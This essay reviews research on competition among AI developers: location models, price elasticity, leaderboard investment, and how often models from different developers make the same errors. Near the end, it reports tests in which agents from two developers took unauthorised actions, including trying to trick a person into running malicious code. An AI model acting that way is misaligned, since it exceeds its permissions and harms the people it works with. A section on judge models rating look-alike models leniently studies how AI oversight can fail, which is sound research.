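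In every pairing of the six models tested, each model had some users once there were enough players. Changing the prompt was a poor substitute for changing the model. Raghavan compared 33 combinations of prompt and randomness setting for each model, and a standard clustering method sorted them all correctly by model.

The paper predicts specialisation, through a different mechanism from the one in logit demand. It predicts that AI developers can win users by filling a gap that other models leave, even with a model that scores worse on a benchmark, and that models are unlikely to stay similar in competitive markets.

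Under logit demand, all products draw customers from one another, and two firms at the same position can both earn a profit. In Raghavan's model, each answer has its own demand, so users who all choose the best answer can only divide its value, while demand for other answers goes unmet. Moving away from rivals is therefore worthwhile even when prices are fixed, a condition under which two firms on Hotelling's line always converge.

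Randomness also has opposite effects in the two models. Language models generate each word, or piece of a word, using the logit formula, with a setting called temperature in place of μ. In the Scattergories tests, players chose the temperature, and raising it kept them from giving the same answers as their rivals. In the 1985 model, more randomness in buyers' choices brought the firms together.

Raghavan's mechanism works only where a copied answer loses value. A correct dose is worth just as much to a hospital when every other hospital's model recommends it, so the mechanism gives hospitals no reason to choose an unusual model. The pressure toward variety is therefore strong in advertising and design but weak in medicine, where a shared error could do more damage.

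## What buyers' choices show about rivalry between AI developers

AI developers compete for people who chat for free, for companies that pay to build software on their models, and for places on public leaderboards. The location models predict a different outcome for each.

Free chatbots are a fixed-price market, so two developers should end up at the centre. More than two should stay there if users' choices are noisy enough.

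Companies that build software on AI models usually pay by the token, which is a word or part of one. Developers in this market choose prices as well as positions, which gives them a reason to differentiate. That reason is stronger if they choose positions first. They are usually assumed to do so because prices are easier to change than positions, but Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found the opposite for closed models, which can be run only with the developer's permission. Weighted by use, the chance that a closed model's price changed in a given week was 0.9 percent, and new versions often launched at their predecessors' prices. Meanwhile, the most-used model typically kept first place for only a few months. A developer that sets a price at launch and keeps it until the next model effectively chooses price and position together. In theory,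 less noise in buyers' choices is then enough to keep rivals at the centre.

Leaderboards have no prices and rank every developer by the same votes, so a developer can't profit there by serving a niche at a high margin. If it specialises, it must be because some abilities cost it less to produce than others.

### Whose users a new model takes

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software builders can use many developers' models through one account. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped immediately, but use of rival developers' models did not visibly change. Google's Gemini releases seemed to bring in new use instead. Many apps also used several models at the same time.

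Plain logit can't produce the Claude pattern. Suppose Claude 3.5 had 25 percent of the market before Claude 3.7 launched, and Claude 3.7 ended up with four times as many users as Claude 3.5. Plain logit keeps the ratio of Claude 3.5's users to its rivals' users at 1 to 3, so Claude 3.7 would take half the market and the rivals would fall from 75 to 37.5 percent. If the two Claude models share a nest with σ = 0.9, the rivals fall only to 72 percent, while Claude 3.7 gets 22 percent and Claude 3.5 drops to 6 percent.

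Demirer and colleagues, whose paper replaces Fradkin's, found the same pattern when Claude 4 Sonnet was released. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* gives Claude Opus 4.5 as another example of a model whose users mostly didn't come from a rival developer.

These comparisons cover about 20 days on either side of a launch, which may be too short to capture switching by companies that need months to change supplier. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gained share gradually while use of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model levelled off. The nested logit also describes the pattern but doesn't identify its cause. Buyers might stay with Claude because they like how it writes or have already built software around it.

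Share prices give a different kind of evidence that some developers are closer rivals than others. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, Taboga (2026) examines the days around July 16, 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers whose models anyone can download, lost 35 and 17 percent of their market value. Futures contracts tied to OpenAI and Anthropic lost 5 and 2 percent. Plain logit predicts that all four would lose buyers in equal proportion. However, other news moved markets that week, and the futures may be thinly traded. Taboga also gives another possible explanation for the smaller American losses, which is that those companies sell software tools, support and contracts that customers trust, as well as models.

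### Prices and the jobs buyers choose models for

By mid-2026 the leading models covered a wide range of prices. Taboga lists these, along with the cost of running each model through the same set of tests:

| Model | Developer | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
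| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

The last column is closer to the price in the theory, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Kimi K3 costs 2.5 times as much as Grok 4.5 per output token, but 3.8 times as much to run on the tests.

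A developer can occupy several positions, unlike the sellers on Hotelling's line. Anthropic sells Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at different combinations of ability, speed and price, and OpenAI does the same with Sol, Terra and Luna. Other developers have looked for gaps in the market. In August 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast model for programming. Before Kimi K3 came out, MiniMax's M3 was the only open model that accepted images and video directly.

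Buyers use different models for different work. Demirer and colleagues found that no model led in every category of use on OpenRouter in 2025, and that programmers chose much more capable models than people who wanted translations. Within a category, though, there was often little variety. Concentration (H) was between 0.3 and 0.5 for programming, health and marketing, equivalent to two or three developers with equal shares, and close to 0.8 for translation. It was much lower across the whole marketplace, so a hospital that counted developers across all categories would overestimate how many were in regular use for work like its own.

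Many companies don't use a second model much either. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models used one of them for over 90 percent of their work. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. The only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's, so a second model often came from the same developer.

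Demirer and colleagues estimated how buyers respond to price by comparing companies that host the same open model at different prices. They found an elasticity of −1.08, meaning that a host with a 1 percent higher price had about 1 percent less use. The estimate was −1.11 when they also accounted for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. A comparison that ignored differences between models gave −0.55, which understates buyers' response to price because better models tend to have both higher prices and more users.

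In the logit formula, a seller with a small share has an elasticity of about −p/μ, so an elasticity of −1.11 would put μ at 0.9 times the price. That seems far too high for companies selling access to an identical model. A seller facing that elasticity would maximise its profit by charging ten times its costs, even though more than 20 hosts offer some of these models. Buyers probably take longer than a day to react to a price change, and popular hosts may run short of capacity, both of which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. OpenRouter's software has the opposite effect, because it automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts.

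This is the noise in buyers' choices between hosts, but the theory depends on the noise in their choices between developers. That can't be estimated in the same way because closed models' prices change too rarely.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's own data, found that total demand responds little to price and took this as a sign that language models are not yet a commodity. That doesn't follow, because total demand for petrol also responds little to price, yet a station that charges more than the one across the road loses customers.

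Closed models still handled about three-quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025, even though open models with similar benchmark scores cost about 90 percent less. This is better evidence of differentiation, because it shows that buyers were paying for something the benchmarks missed. But by July 2026, according to Taboga, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 23 percent of the tokens, down from 62 percent in January. Weekly use of those developers' closed models still grew almost fortyfold over the eighteen months to July, so cheaper models could have gained most of their share from new work, without many existing customers leaving.

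### Investing to win votes

Arena, a public website, shows a user two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better. Its scores follow the logit formula for two products. A model that is d points ahead wins with probability

1/[1 + 10^(−d/400)]

so a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of votes between the two models. Since 10^(d/400) is the same as exp(d/174), this is logit demand with μ set at about 174 points.

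In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model developers who invest to win such votes. Each developer has a production function that turns its investments into levels of several capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. In each category, its chance of beating a rival depends on the difference between their capabilities. Its payoff is its weighted average win rate across categories, minus the cost of its investments. Two developers have the same capability profile if their capabilities are in the same proportions, even if one is better at everything.

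If developers have identical production functions, there is an equilibrium in which they all invest identically. They face the same costs and rewards, so the best investment for one is also best for the others. Raman and colleagues extend this to developers with similar methods, whose profiles are also similar as long as small changes in incentives don't cause large changes in investment.

Developers with different strengths can specialise completely. Suppose two developers compete in two categories that count equally, coding and mathematics. If the first developer invests x in coding, its coding capability is ln(1 + x). The same investment in mathematics gives it a quarter as much capability there. The second developer has the opposite strengths. Each unit of investment costs 1/18, in the same units as the win rate, and μ = 1.

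Suppose each invests 1 in its stronger category and nothing in the other. It then leads by ln 2 where it is strong and wins two-thirds of those votes, but wins only one-third in the other category. In either category, a small gain in capability raises its win rate there at a rate of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Investing slightly more in its strength adds capability at a rate of 1/2, because returns diminish. The benefit, after halving it because each category has half the weight, is

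1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18

which exactly equals the cost. In the weaker category, investment adds capability at a rate of only 1/4, and the benefit is 1/36. Neither developer gains by changing anything, so one makes a coding model and the other a mathematics model.

For other values of μ, the 2/9 becomes P(1 − P)/μ, where P is the win rate in the stronger category. This number is the same in both categories, so noise affects how much the developers invest but not which category gives the better return on investment. At μ = 2, each developer still invests only in its stronger category, but invests about 0.12 instead of 1. Above μ = 2.25, neither invests anything.

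Developers can also use very different methods and end up with almost the same product. In a second example, mathematics counts for 65 percent of the score and coding for 35 percent. There are two kinds of investment, labelled here as data and practice problems for illustration. For the first developer, practice problems mainly improve mathematics and data mainly improves coding. For the second, the effects are reversed. Both want to improve at mathematics because it counts for more, so the first spends only on practice problems and the second only on data. The first ends up with a capability of 0.326 in mathematics and 0.022 in coding, and the second with 0.292 in mathematics and 0.021 in coding.

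Noise matters more for whether an equilibrium exists. Suppose there is one category, each unit of investment adds one unit of capability and costs 0.1, and the noise level μ is 1. If one developer invests nothing, the other does best by investing 2.06, which wins it 89 percent of votes. The first could then invest 4.13 and win 89 percent itself, raising its payoff after costs from 0.11 to 0.47. If they invest equally, either can gain by investing slightly more. They therefore keep overtaking each other, much as Hotelling's sellers do when a third joins them. Raman and colleagues show that in this example, whenever μ is below 2.5, there is no equilibrium in which each developer settles on a definite investment. With more noise there is one, in which neither developer invests.

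Their general condition for an equilibrium is that returns to investment diminish quickly enough relative to how sharply votes respond to a lead. If capability is a ln(1 + x), the condition is a ≤ μ, so more noise makes it easier to meet. The coding and mathematics example just meets it, because its largest a is 1 and μ = 1.

In the 1985 model, noise weakens a firm's reason to leave the centre. The model here has no centre, and whether developers converge or specialise depends on what their methods are good at producing. If competing developers adopt the same methods, this model predicts similar products however noisy the votes are.

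### Smaller gaps between developers

Raman and colleagues then looked at Arena scores for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, focusing on eight categories. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, the gap to the 20th by 61 percent, and the gap to the 50th by 66 percent.

Developers also improved most where they were weakest. Across 106 releases in which one of 12 developers replaced its best model, the new model improved by an extra 4.8 points in a category for every 10 points by which the old one had trailed the leading rival there. Errors in the scores could produce this pattern by themselves, because a model that scores low by chance tends to be followed by one that scores higher. In a test on separate data, that effect produced only about 1 extra point per 10.

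But competition may not be the cause. Raman and colleagues also separated the effect of a developer's own weakness from that of its rival's strength, and found no sign that a stronger rival led to a better new model. Developers might find it easier to improve what they are bad at.

To look for lasting specialities, they took the category scores of each developer's best model and subtracted the model's overall strength and the average score in each category. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of zero in every quarter. For example, Cohere was consistently better at creative writing than its overall strength would suggest, and Anthropic was consistently worse in the general English category. If each sign had been an independent coin toss, the chance of at least one of the 104 combinations doing this would have been about 10 percent, although successive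 models from one developer are hardly independent.

The paper reports little evidence of a profile common to all developers, because their remaining strengths were no more alike, on average, than randomly shuffled ones. But this test couldn't have found a common profile, since subtracting the category averages removes anything that all developers share. The size of the remaining differences is more informative. These differences grew at first and then shrank, so developers have recently become less specialised, though they have kept some of their old strengths.

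The smaller gaps also may not reflect smaller differences in quality, because Arena fixes the noise at 174 points and its scores therefore measure quality relative to noise. A gap that falls from 100 points to 47 could mean that the models became more alike, or that voters became worse at telling good answers apart, with μ doubling and the difference in quality staying the same. Users who ask easy questions would see two good answers in either case.

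Use has become less concentrated among AI developers as their capability scores have converged. The effective number of developers on OpenRouter rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. How much protection this gives against correlated failure depends on how similar their models' errors are, which capability scores don't measure. For example, a 2.7-fold rise could take the effective number from 3 to 8.1. If the models' errors were independent, the protection would also rise 2.7-fold. If the error correlation were 0.5, the effective number of independent developers would rise only from 1.5 to 1.8.

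### Measuring choice noise

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of buyers' tastes. It fits a logit model to about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, and lets tastes vary between users. Accuracy mattered most on average, but users disagreed about style. For instance, the average user slightly preferred answers with tables, but 42 percent of users preferred answers without them. Of ten well-known models, the best one for the average user was not the best for 53 percent of users. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) also finds that tastes differ mainly over style. Both results support treating accuracy as a mostly vertical difference between models and style as a mostly horizontal one.

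These estimates can't be used to find μ, because Fradkin and colleagues set it to 1 and measured everything else relative to it. They also treated each vote as coming from a different person, so some of the variety they found may come from the same people wanting different things on different days.

Single votes are also noisier than purchases. Only 9 percent of the variation in answers' accuracy was between models. The rest was between answers from the same model, so a voter may reject the better model because it happened to give a poor answer. A company choosing a supplier can run many comparisons. If the better model loses 36 percent of votes only because of such luck, it will win a majority of 100 independent votes more than 99 percent of the time. But if 36 percent of buyers really prefer its rival, more testing won't change their minds.

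The theory's thresholds compare μ with the distance cost, and the same study gives a rough idea of their relative size. Fradkin and colleagues calculated how much users would gain, compared with always using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a system that knew their tastes picked the best of ten answers for them. The average gain was 0.81μ with one answer from each of ten models and 0.55μ with ten answers from Gemini alone, so using ten models instead of one added only about a quarter of μ.

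Small differences between existing models don't prove that distance costs are low. If developers have already made their models similar, buyers gain little from choosing among them, even if they would strongly prefer something different.

Style may also be a poor reason to build a separate model. Fradkin and colleagues described a user's tastes in the instructions to Gemini and predicted, from their estimates rather than new votes, that its new answers would beat its old ones 68 percent of the time. A developer can therefore sell one model to people with quite different tastes in style, though it can't so easily give the model a new skill by changing its instructions.

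Arena hides the models' names, so its votes don't reflect brand, habit or the difficulty of switching. In real purchases these are hard to separate from taste. Taboga lists saved conversations, coding tools set up for one model, access permissions and instructions tuned to one model's behaviour among the things that make it hard to leave a developer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds experience. In its model, a company that builds on one family of models learns how to adapt it cheaply, and loses some of that advantage if it moves to another family. This would explain why companies moved so readily from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 but not from a rival to Claude.

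Switching costs can make μ look much larger than it is. Suppose two equally good products each have half the market, and switching costs a buyer 2μ. About 88 percent of buyers will stay with their current product, and a small price cut will attract only 42 percent as many buyers as it would if switching were free. A researcher who left out switching costs would estimate μ at 2.4 times its true value.

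The difference between unseen tastes and switching costs affects how developers position their products as well as how they price them. Unseen tastes protect every developer, including a new one that copies a rival, but switching costs protect only those that already have customers. A large enough saving can also overcome switching costs. Taboga cites Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

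A developer could separate the two by offering random discounts to both new customers, who have built nothing yet, and established ones. If μ were high, even the new customers would respond weakly. To measure substitution, Demirer and colleagues would ideally give a random group of users access to a new model and compare them with everyone else, but they had no such experiment to use. The existing data show that buyers don't treat different developers' models as identical, but they can't show whether μ is above or below a threshold such as t/4.

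## How often models from different developers fail on the same things

Buyers may prefer one developer's model to another's for its tone, price or skills even if both models get the same questions wrong. Finding out whether one model would help as a fallback for the other requires giving both the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

Suppose two models each get 500 of a hospital's 10,000 cases wrong, and both are wrong on 150 cases, compared with the 25 expected if their errors were independent. The error correlation ρ is then 0.26. The second model is right on the other 350 cases that the first gets wrong. Staff may not know which model to believe in those cases, but the disagreement gives them a reason to check.

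It also matters how often the models give the same wrong answer when both fail. If they do so in 90 of the 150 shared failures, comparing their answers would reveal a problem in 760 of the 850 cases where at least one model is wrong, but miss the 90 where the answers match.

### The same wrong answer

The largest comparison of models' wrong answers comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They collected the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60 percent on HELM. Picking at random among the wrong options would give 13 and 33 percent. (Most of the Hugging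 Face questions had ten options, while HELM's had four.)

More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. In a regression on the HELM data, agreement was an estimated 13.5 percentage points higher when both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company added about 2 points. But on the Hugging Face questions, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, while a shared company added about 7 and a shared base architecture about 8.

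On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two, so a buyer who wanted independent suppliers could easily have picked that pair.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate each of 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from errors in the human ratings. If the human rater is too harsh on a candidate, every model that rates the candidate fairly appears to make the same mistake.

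A simulated job market used the ratings to decide who got interviews. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest among those applying for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently, an applicant would have a 0.3 percent chance (0.75^20) of getting no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got none. If every firm used the same model, 75 percent would get none, because all the firms would interview the same people.

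However, 20 perfect models would also choose the same best quarter of applicants and reject the other 75 percent. The number of applicants whom every firm rejects therefore reflects shared accuracy as well as shared error, and Kim and colleagues accept that some of those applicants may have been unsuitable.

They then let each firm hire one person and let applicants choose between offers. Successful applicants liked their jobs most when all the firms used the same model, as Peng and Garg had predicted. Firms did best when each used one of the latest models. Those models made more similar errors than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

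### When one model grades another

Developers and researchers often use one model to grade another's answers. A grader that shares the other model's misconceptions will mark its mistakes as correct. To study this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) needed a measure of similarity that didn't rise merely because both models were accurate.

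Two independent models that are each 90 percent accurate will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent by chance. Two that are 50 percent accurate match on only 50 percent. An older measure, error consistency, adjusts for this by calculating

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The accurate pair would score 0.5 if they matched on 91 percent of questions, and the weaker pair if they matched on 75 percent.

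Goel and colleagues kept this formula but changed what counts as agreement. In their version, called CAPA, two different wrong answers are a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. For questions with k options, chance agreement is

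a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer. If both are 0.7 and there are four options, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. Two models with an observed agreement of 0.76 would then have a CAPA score of 0.5. A score of 0 means that they agree as often as independent models would.

Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

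Models used as judges give higher marks to models that resemble them, partly because better models both deserve higher marks and resemble good judges. After adjusting for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 between marks and similarity for every judge. Kim and colleagues also found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, particularly those from their own company. The judges underrated stronger models because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. A hospital that uses one model to audit another could therefore get a reassuring report because the two models are alike.

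Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Similarity was higher in the more accurate bands. Both 2025 studies therefore found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, although they used different measures and tested models that are now well behind the leading ones.

### A different model or a different developer

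Several studies from 2026 report error correlations directly, so we can compare running the same model twice, adding another model from the same developer, and adding one from a rival.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which small language models bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics, science and general knowledge. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and in some tests read the verdict from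 a model's internal activity instead of its text.

| Study | Two runs of one model | Different models, same developer or family | Different developers or families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | – | 0.40 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.91 | No clear difference from other pairs | 0.59 (all pairs of different models) |
| Chen, mixed questions | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
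| Gorbett and colleagues, internal activity | – | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Each row covers a different task, so the numbers can be compared along a row but not down a column. In the two studies that ran the same model more than once, replacing the second run with a different model lowered the correlation by about 0.3. Choosing that model from another developer or family, instead of the same one, lowered it by 0.1 or less. A second model from the same developer may therefore protect against wrong answers nearly as well as a rival's, though it would be little help if the developer's servers went down.

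Correlation is also only half of what determines how often both models fail. Gorbett and colleagues use the general formula for two models with failure rates q₁ and q₂:

P(both fail) = q₁q₂ + ρ√[q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)]

Suppose a hospital's main model fails on 5 percent of cases. If a fallback from the same family also fails on 5 percent, and the correlation between their failures is ρ = 0.36, both models fail on 1.96 percent of cases. An equally accurate fallback from another family, with ρ = 0.26, lowers that to 1.49 percent. But if the fallback from another family fails on 10 percent of cases, both models fail on 2.2 percent, so the same-family fallback is better. The two options are about equal when the fallback from another family fails on 8 percent.

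The same thing happened in tests by Gorbett and colleagues. Pairing models from different families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only slightly, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models' internal activity, the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, even though the correlation fell.

### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs of models can badly understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all 67 models on a set of mathematics problems. It predicted that they would all be wrong on 2.3 percent of the problems, but they were all wrong on 5.2 percent, or 17 out of 330. The best model was wrong on 16.4 percent, and on nearly a third of those problems the other 66 models were all wrong too.

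The form of the question made a large difference to how often all the models failed together. Each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. Chen then removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked the models to write their own answers. Every model was wrong on 10 of the 79, or 12.7 percent.

Guessing probably explains much of this change. If 52 models guess independently on a four-option question, the chance that they all get it wrong is about one in three million. But lucky guesses don't help a hospital that can't tell them from reliable answers, and patients' problems rarely come with four options. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably understate how often all available models would fail on the same problem in practice.

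These rates are based on few events, and the plausible range for the 12.7 percent is about 6 to 22 percent. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong at once. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested this by removing the 5.5 percent of its estimation questions with suspect answers, which changed the average shared error by only about 5 percent. A few such mistakes would matter more among Chen's 17 problems.

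Majority votes among models do poorly because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model alone. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 70 percent of the time would reach 95 percent by voting. But the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

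*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine models on a grading panel were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. By the effective-number formula, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. In programming, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared 12 models on 224 problems. Voting gave less than half the improvement possible if the models failed independently, and no combination beat the best single model. Groups of different models still did somewhat better than repeated attempts by one model.

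For 98.4 percent of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one model was right, but it was hard to tell which one. Chen tried four automatic methods of choosing the best model for each question, and the most successful achieved only about 9 percent of the possible gain. A doctor who can check the answers might do better, but checking takes time and knowledge, and the hospital may have bought the models to reduce the need for both.

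### Hard questions or shared flaws

Difficult questions can produce a high ρ by themselves. Suppose two models face 1,000 cases. On 800 easy ones, neither ever fails. On 200 hard ones, each fails with probability one half, independently of the other. Each model is then wrong in 100 cases, and both are wrong in 50. If someone ignored difficulty, they would expect only 10 shared failures and would calculate

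ρ = (0.05 − 0.10²)/(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.44

Among the hard cases alone, the correlation is zero.

Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues compared their results with models that pick evenly among the wrong options. But if one tempting option on each question attracts 76 percent of wrong answers and the other two wrong options attract 12 percent each, two models that choose independently will pick the same wrong answer about 61 percent of the time when both are wrong. That is almost exactly the rate on HELM.

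Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this objection on the same two leaderboards in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each answer option's difficulty, then predicts how often each model should be right. Excess correlation is the agreement that these predictions don't explain. On HELM, accounting for difficulty removed most of the excess correlation and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

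That might mean that HELM's models err independently once difficulty is taken into account, or that the method counts shared errors as difficulty, since it estimates which options are difficult from the models' own answers. If every model learned the same false fact from the same website, the question would simply be classed as difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared to have almost no excess correlation, even though they probably share methods and data. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, for which different questions were difficult. Jo and colleagues therefore warn that shared errors are hardest to detect when all the models make them.

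They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as the result of independent choices. Researchers can't choose a baseline from the data alone, so they have to decide which similarities they regard as normal.

Shared errors are especially clear in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. An error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.74, 0.75 or 0.82, depending on the pair. Spiro describes the models as one oracle with noise and contrasts these correlations with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

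But all the forecasters face the same outcomes, so the unpredictable part of an outcome adds the same error to every forecast. Suppose every event is a fair coin toss, and each forecaster predicts 50 percent plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and the noise adds 0.04, so the correlation between two forecasters' errors is 0.25/0.29 = 0.86. That is higher than any of Spiro's figures, even though these forecasters share no mistaken belief.

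Luck doesn't account for all of Spiro's result. The forecasting website's human community had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the models, so some of the models' error was avoidable. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen. The models may have seen some outcomes in training, but removing the 27 percent of questions where this seemed likely barely changed the average correlation.

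The baseline objection leaves several findings standing:

- The rates at which all the models in a test failed don't depend on a baseline. In the example with 200 hard cases, the fallback is wrong in half of the main model's failures, whatever the reason. The reason matters when deciding whether a different fallback would do better.
- Two runs of one model share more errors than two different models do. Both kinds of pair answered the same questions, so difficulty alone can't easily explain the gap.
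- On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Jo and colleagues still found two clusters of models. Overall accuracy and subject matter did not explain the clusters, but the models' developers and families largely did.

The claim that better models make more similar mistakes is less certain. Accurate models fail mostly on the hardest questions, which may also have the most plausible wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct and that better models may choose them more often. However, Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions in a preliminary check.

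In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a baseline that allows for tempting wrong answers. For each question, they estimated from the other models' behaviour how often two models would agree on a wrong answer. They then asked whether a separate measure of how much two models differ could predict which pairs agreed less often than estimated.

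Tieman and Markou used a measure based on file compression to compare answers that 38 models from 20 providers gave to 100 open-ended prompts. If two answers compress into a much smaller file together than apart, they share patterns of wording or structure. The measure adjusts for length and for the characters used. On ten unrelated benchmarks, pairs of models with less shared structure gave the same wrong answer less often. The average correlation between difference in structure and shared wrong answers was −0.22, after adjusting for accuracy and for differences in what the answers meant. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four.

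They also used the measure to pick varied groups of five models. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups. All five models were wrong on only 0.39 fewer questions per 100. So a buyer could use ordinary conversations to find models whose failures overlap somewhat less, but a buyer who needs only one of the models to be right would gain little.

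Gorecki and Hardt, in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compared 50 models and also reached a middle position, finding that the models were alike but that changing the prompt produced some variety. In the programming study, by contrast, prompt style had almost no effect on whether models failed together.

### From wrong answers to unsafe behaviour

A model can also fail by helping with something dangerous, deceiving its user or acting without permission. There is much less evidence on whether models from different developers share these weaknesses. Exam questions have answer keys, and it costs little to run thousands of them on hundreds of models. Safety tests often need longer scenarios, and people may disagree about what counts as a failure. A measure comparable to ρ would need results for each scenario from several developers' models, including the scenarios in which they behaved well.

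The study by Gorbett and colleagues bears fairly closely on safety, because one common safety measure is to have a second model check the first. Judging by their written verdicts, two models both accepted an average of 13.3 percent of the false claims they saw. A check that relies on the models disagreeing would miss all of these. But accepting a false statement about arithmetic is very different from approving a harmful action.

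Britain's AI Security Institute has tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. One company's agent would be a better fallback for the other's if the two rarely misbehave in the same situation.

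Two models' failure rates don't determine how often they fail on the same cases, even when the rates are far apart. Suppose there are 100 questions that neither model can answer. Instead of admitting that it doesn't know, one model guesses on 60 of them and the other on 5. Those 5 might all be among the 60, or none of them might be. If the models guessed on 60 and 50 questions, they could both guess on anywhere from 10 to 50 of the same ones.

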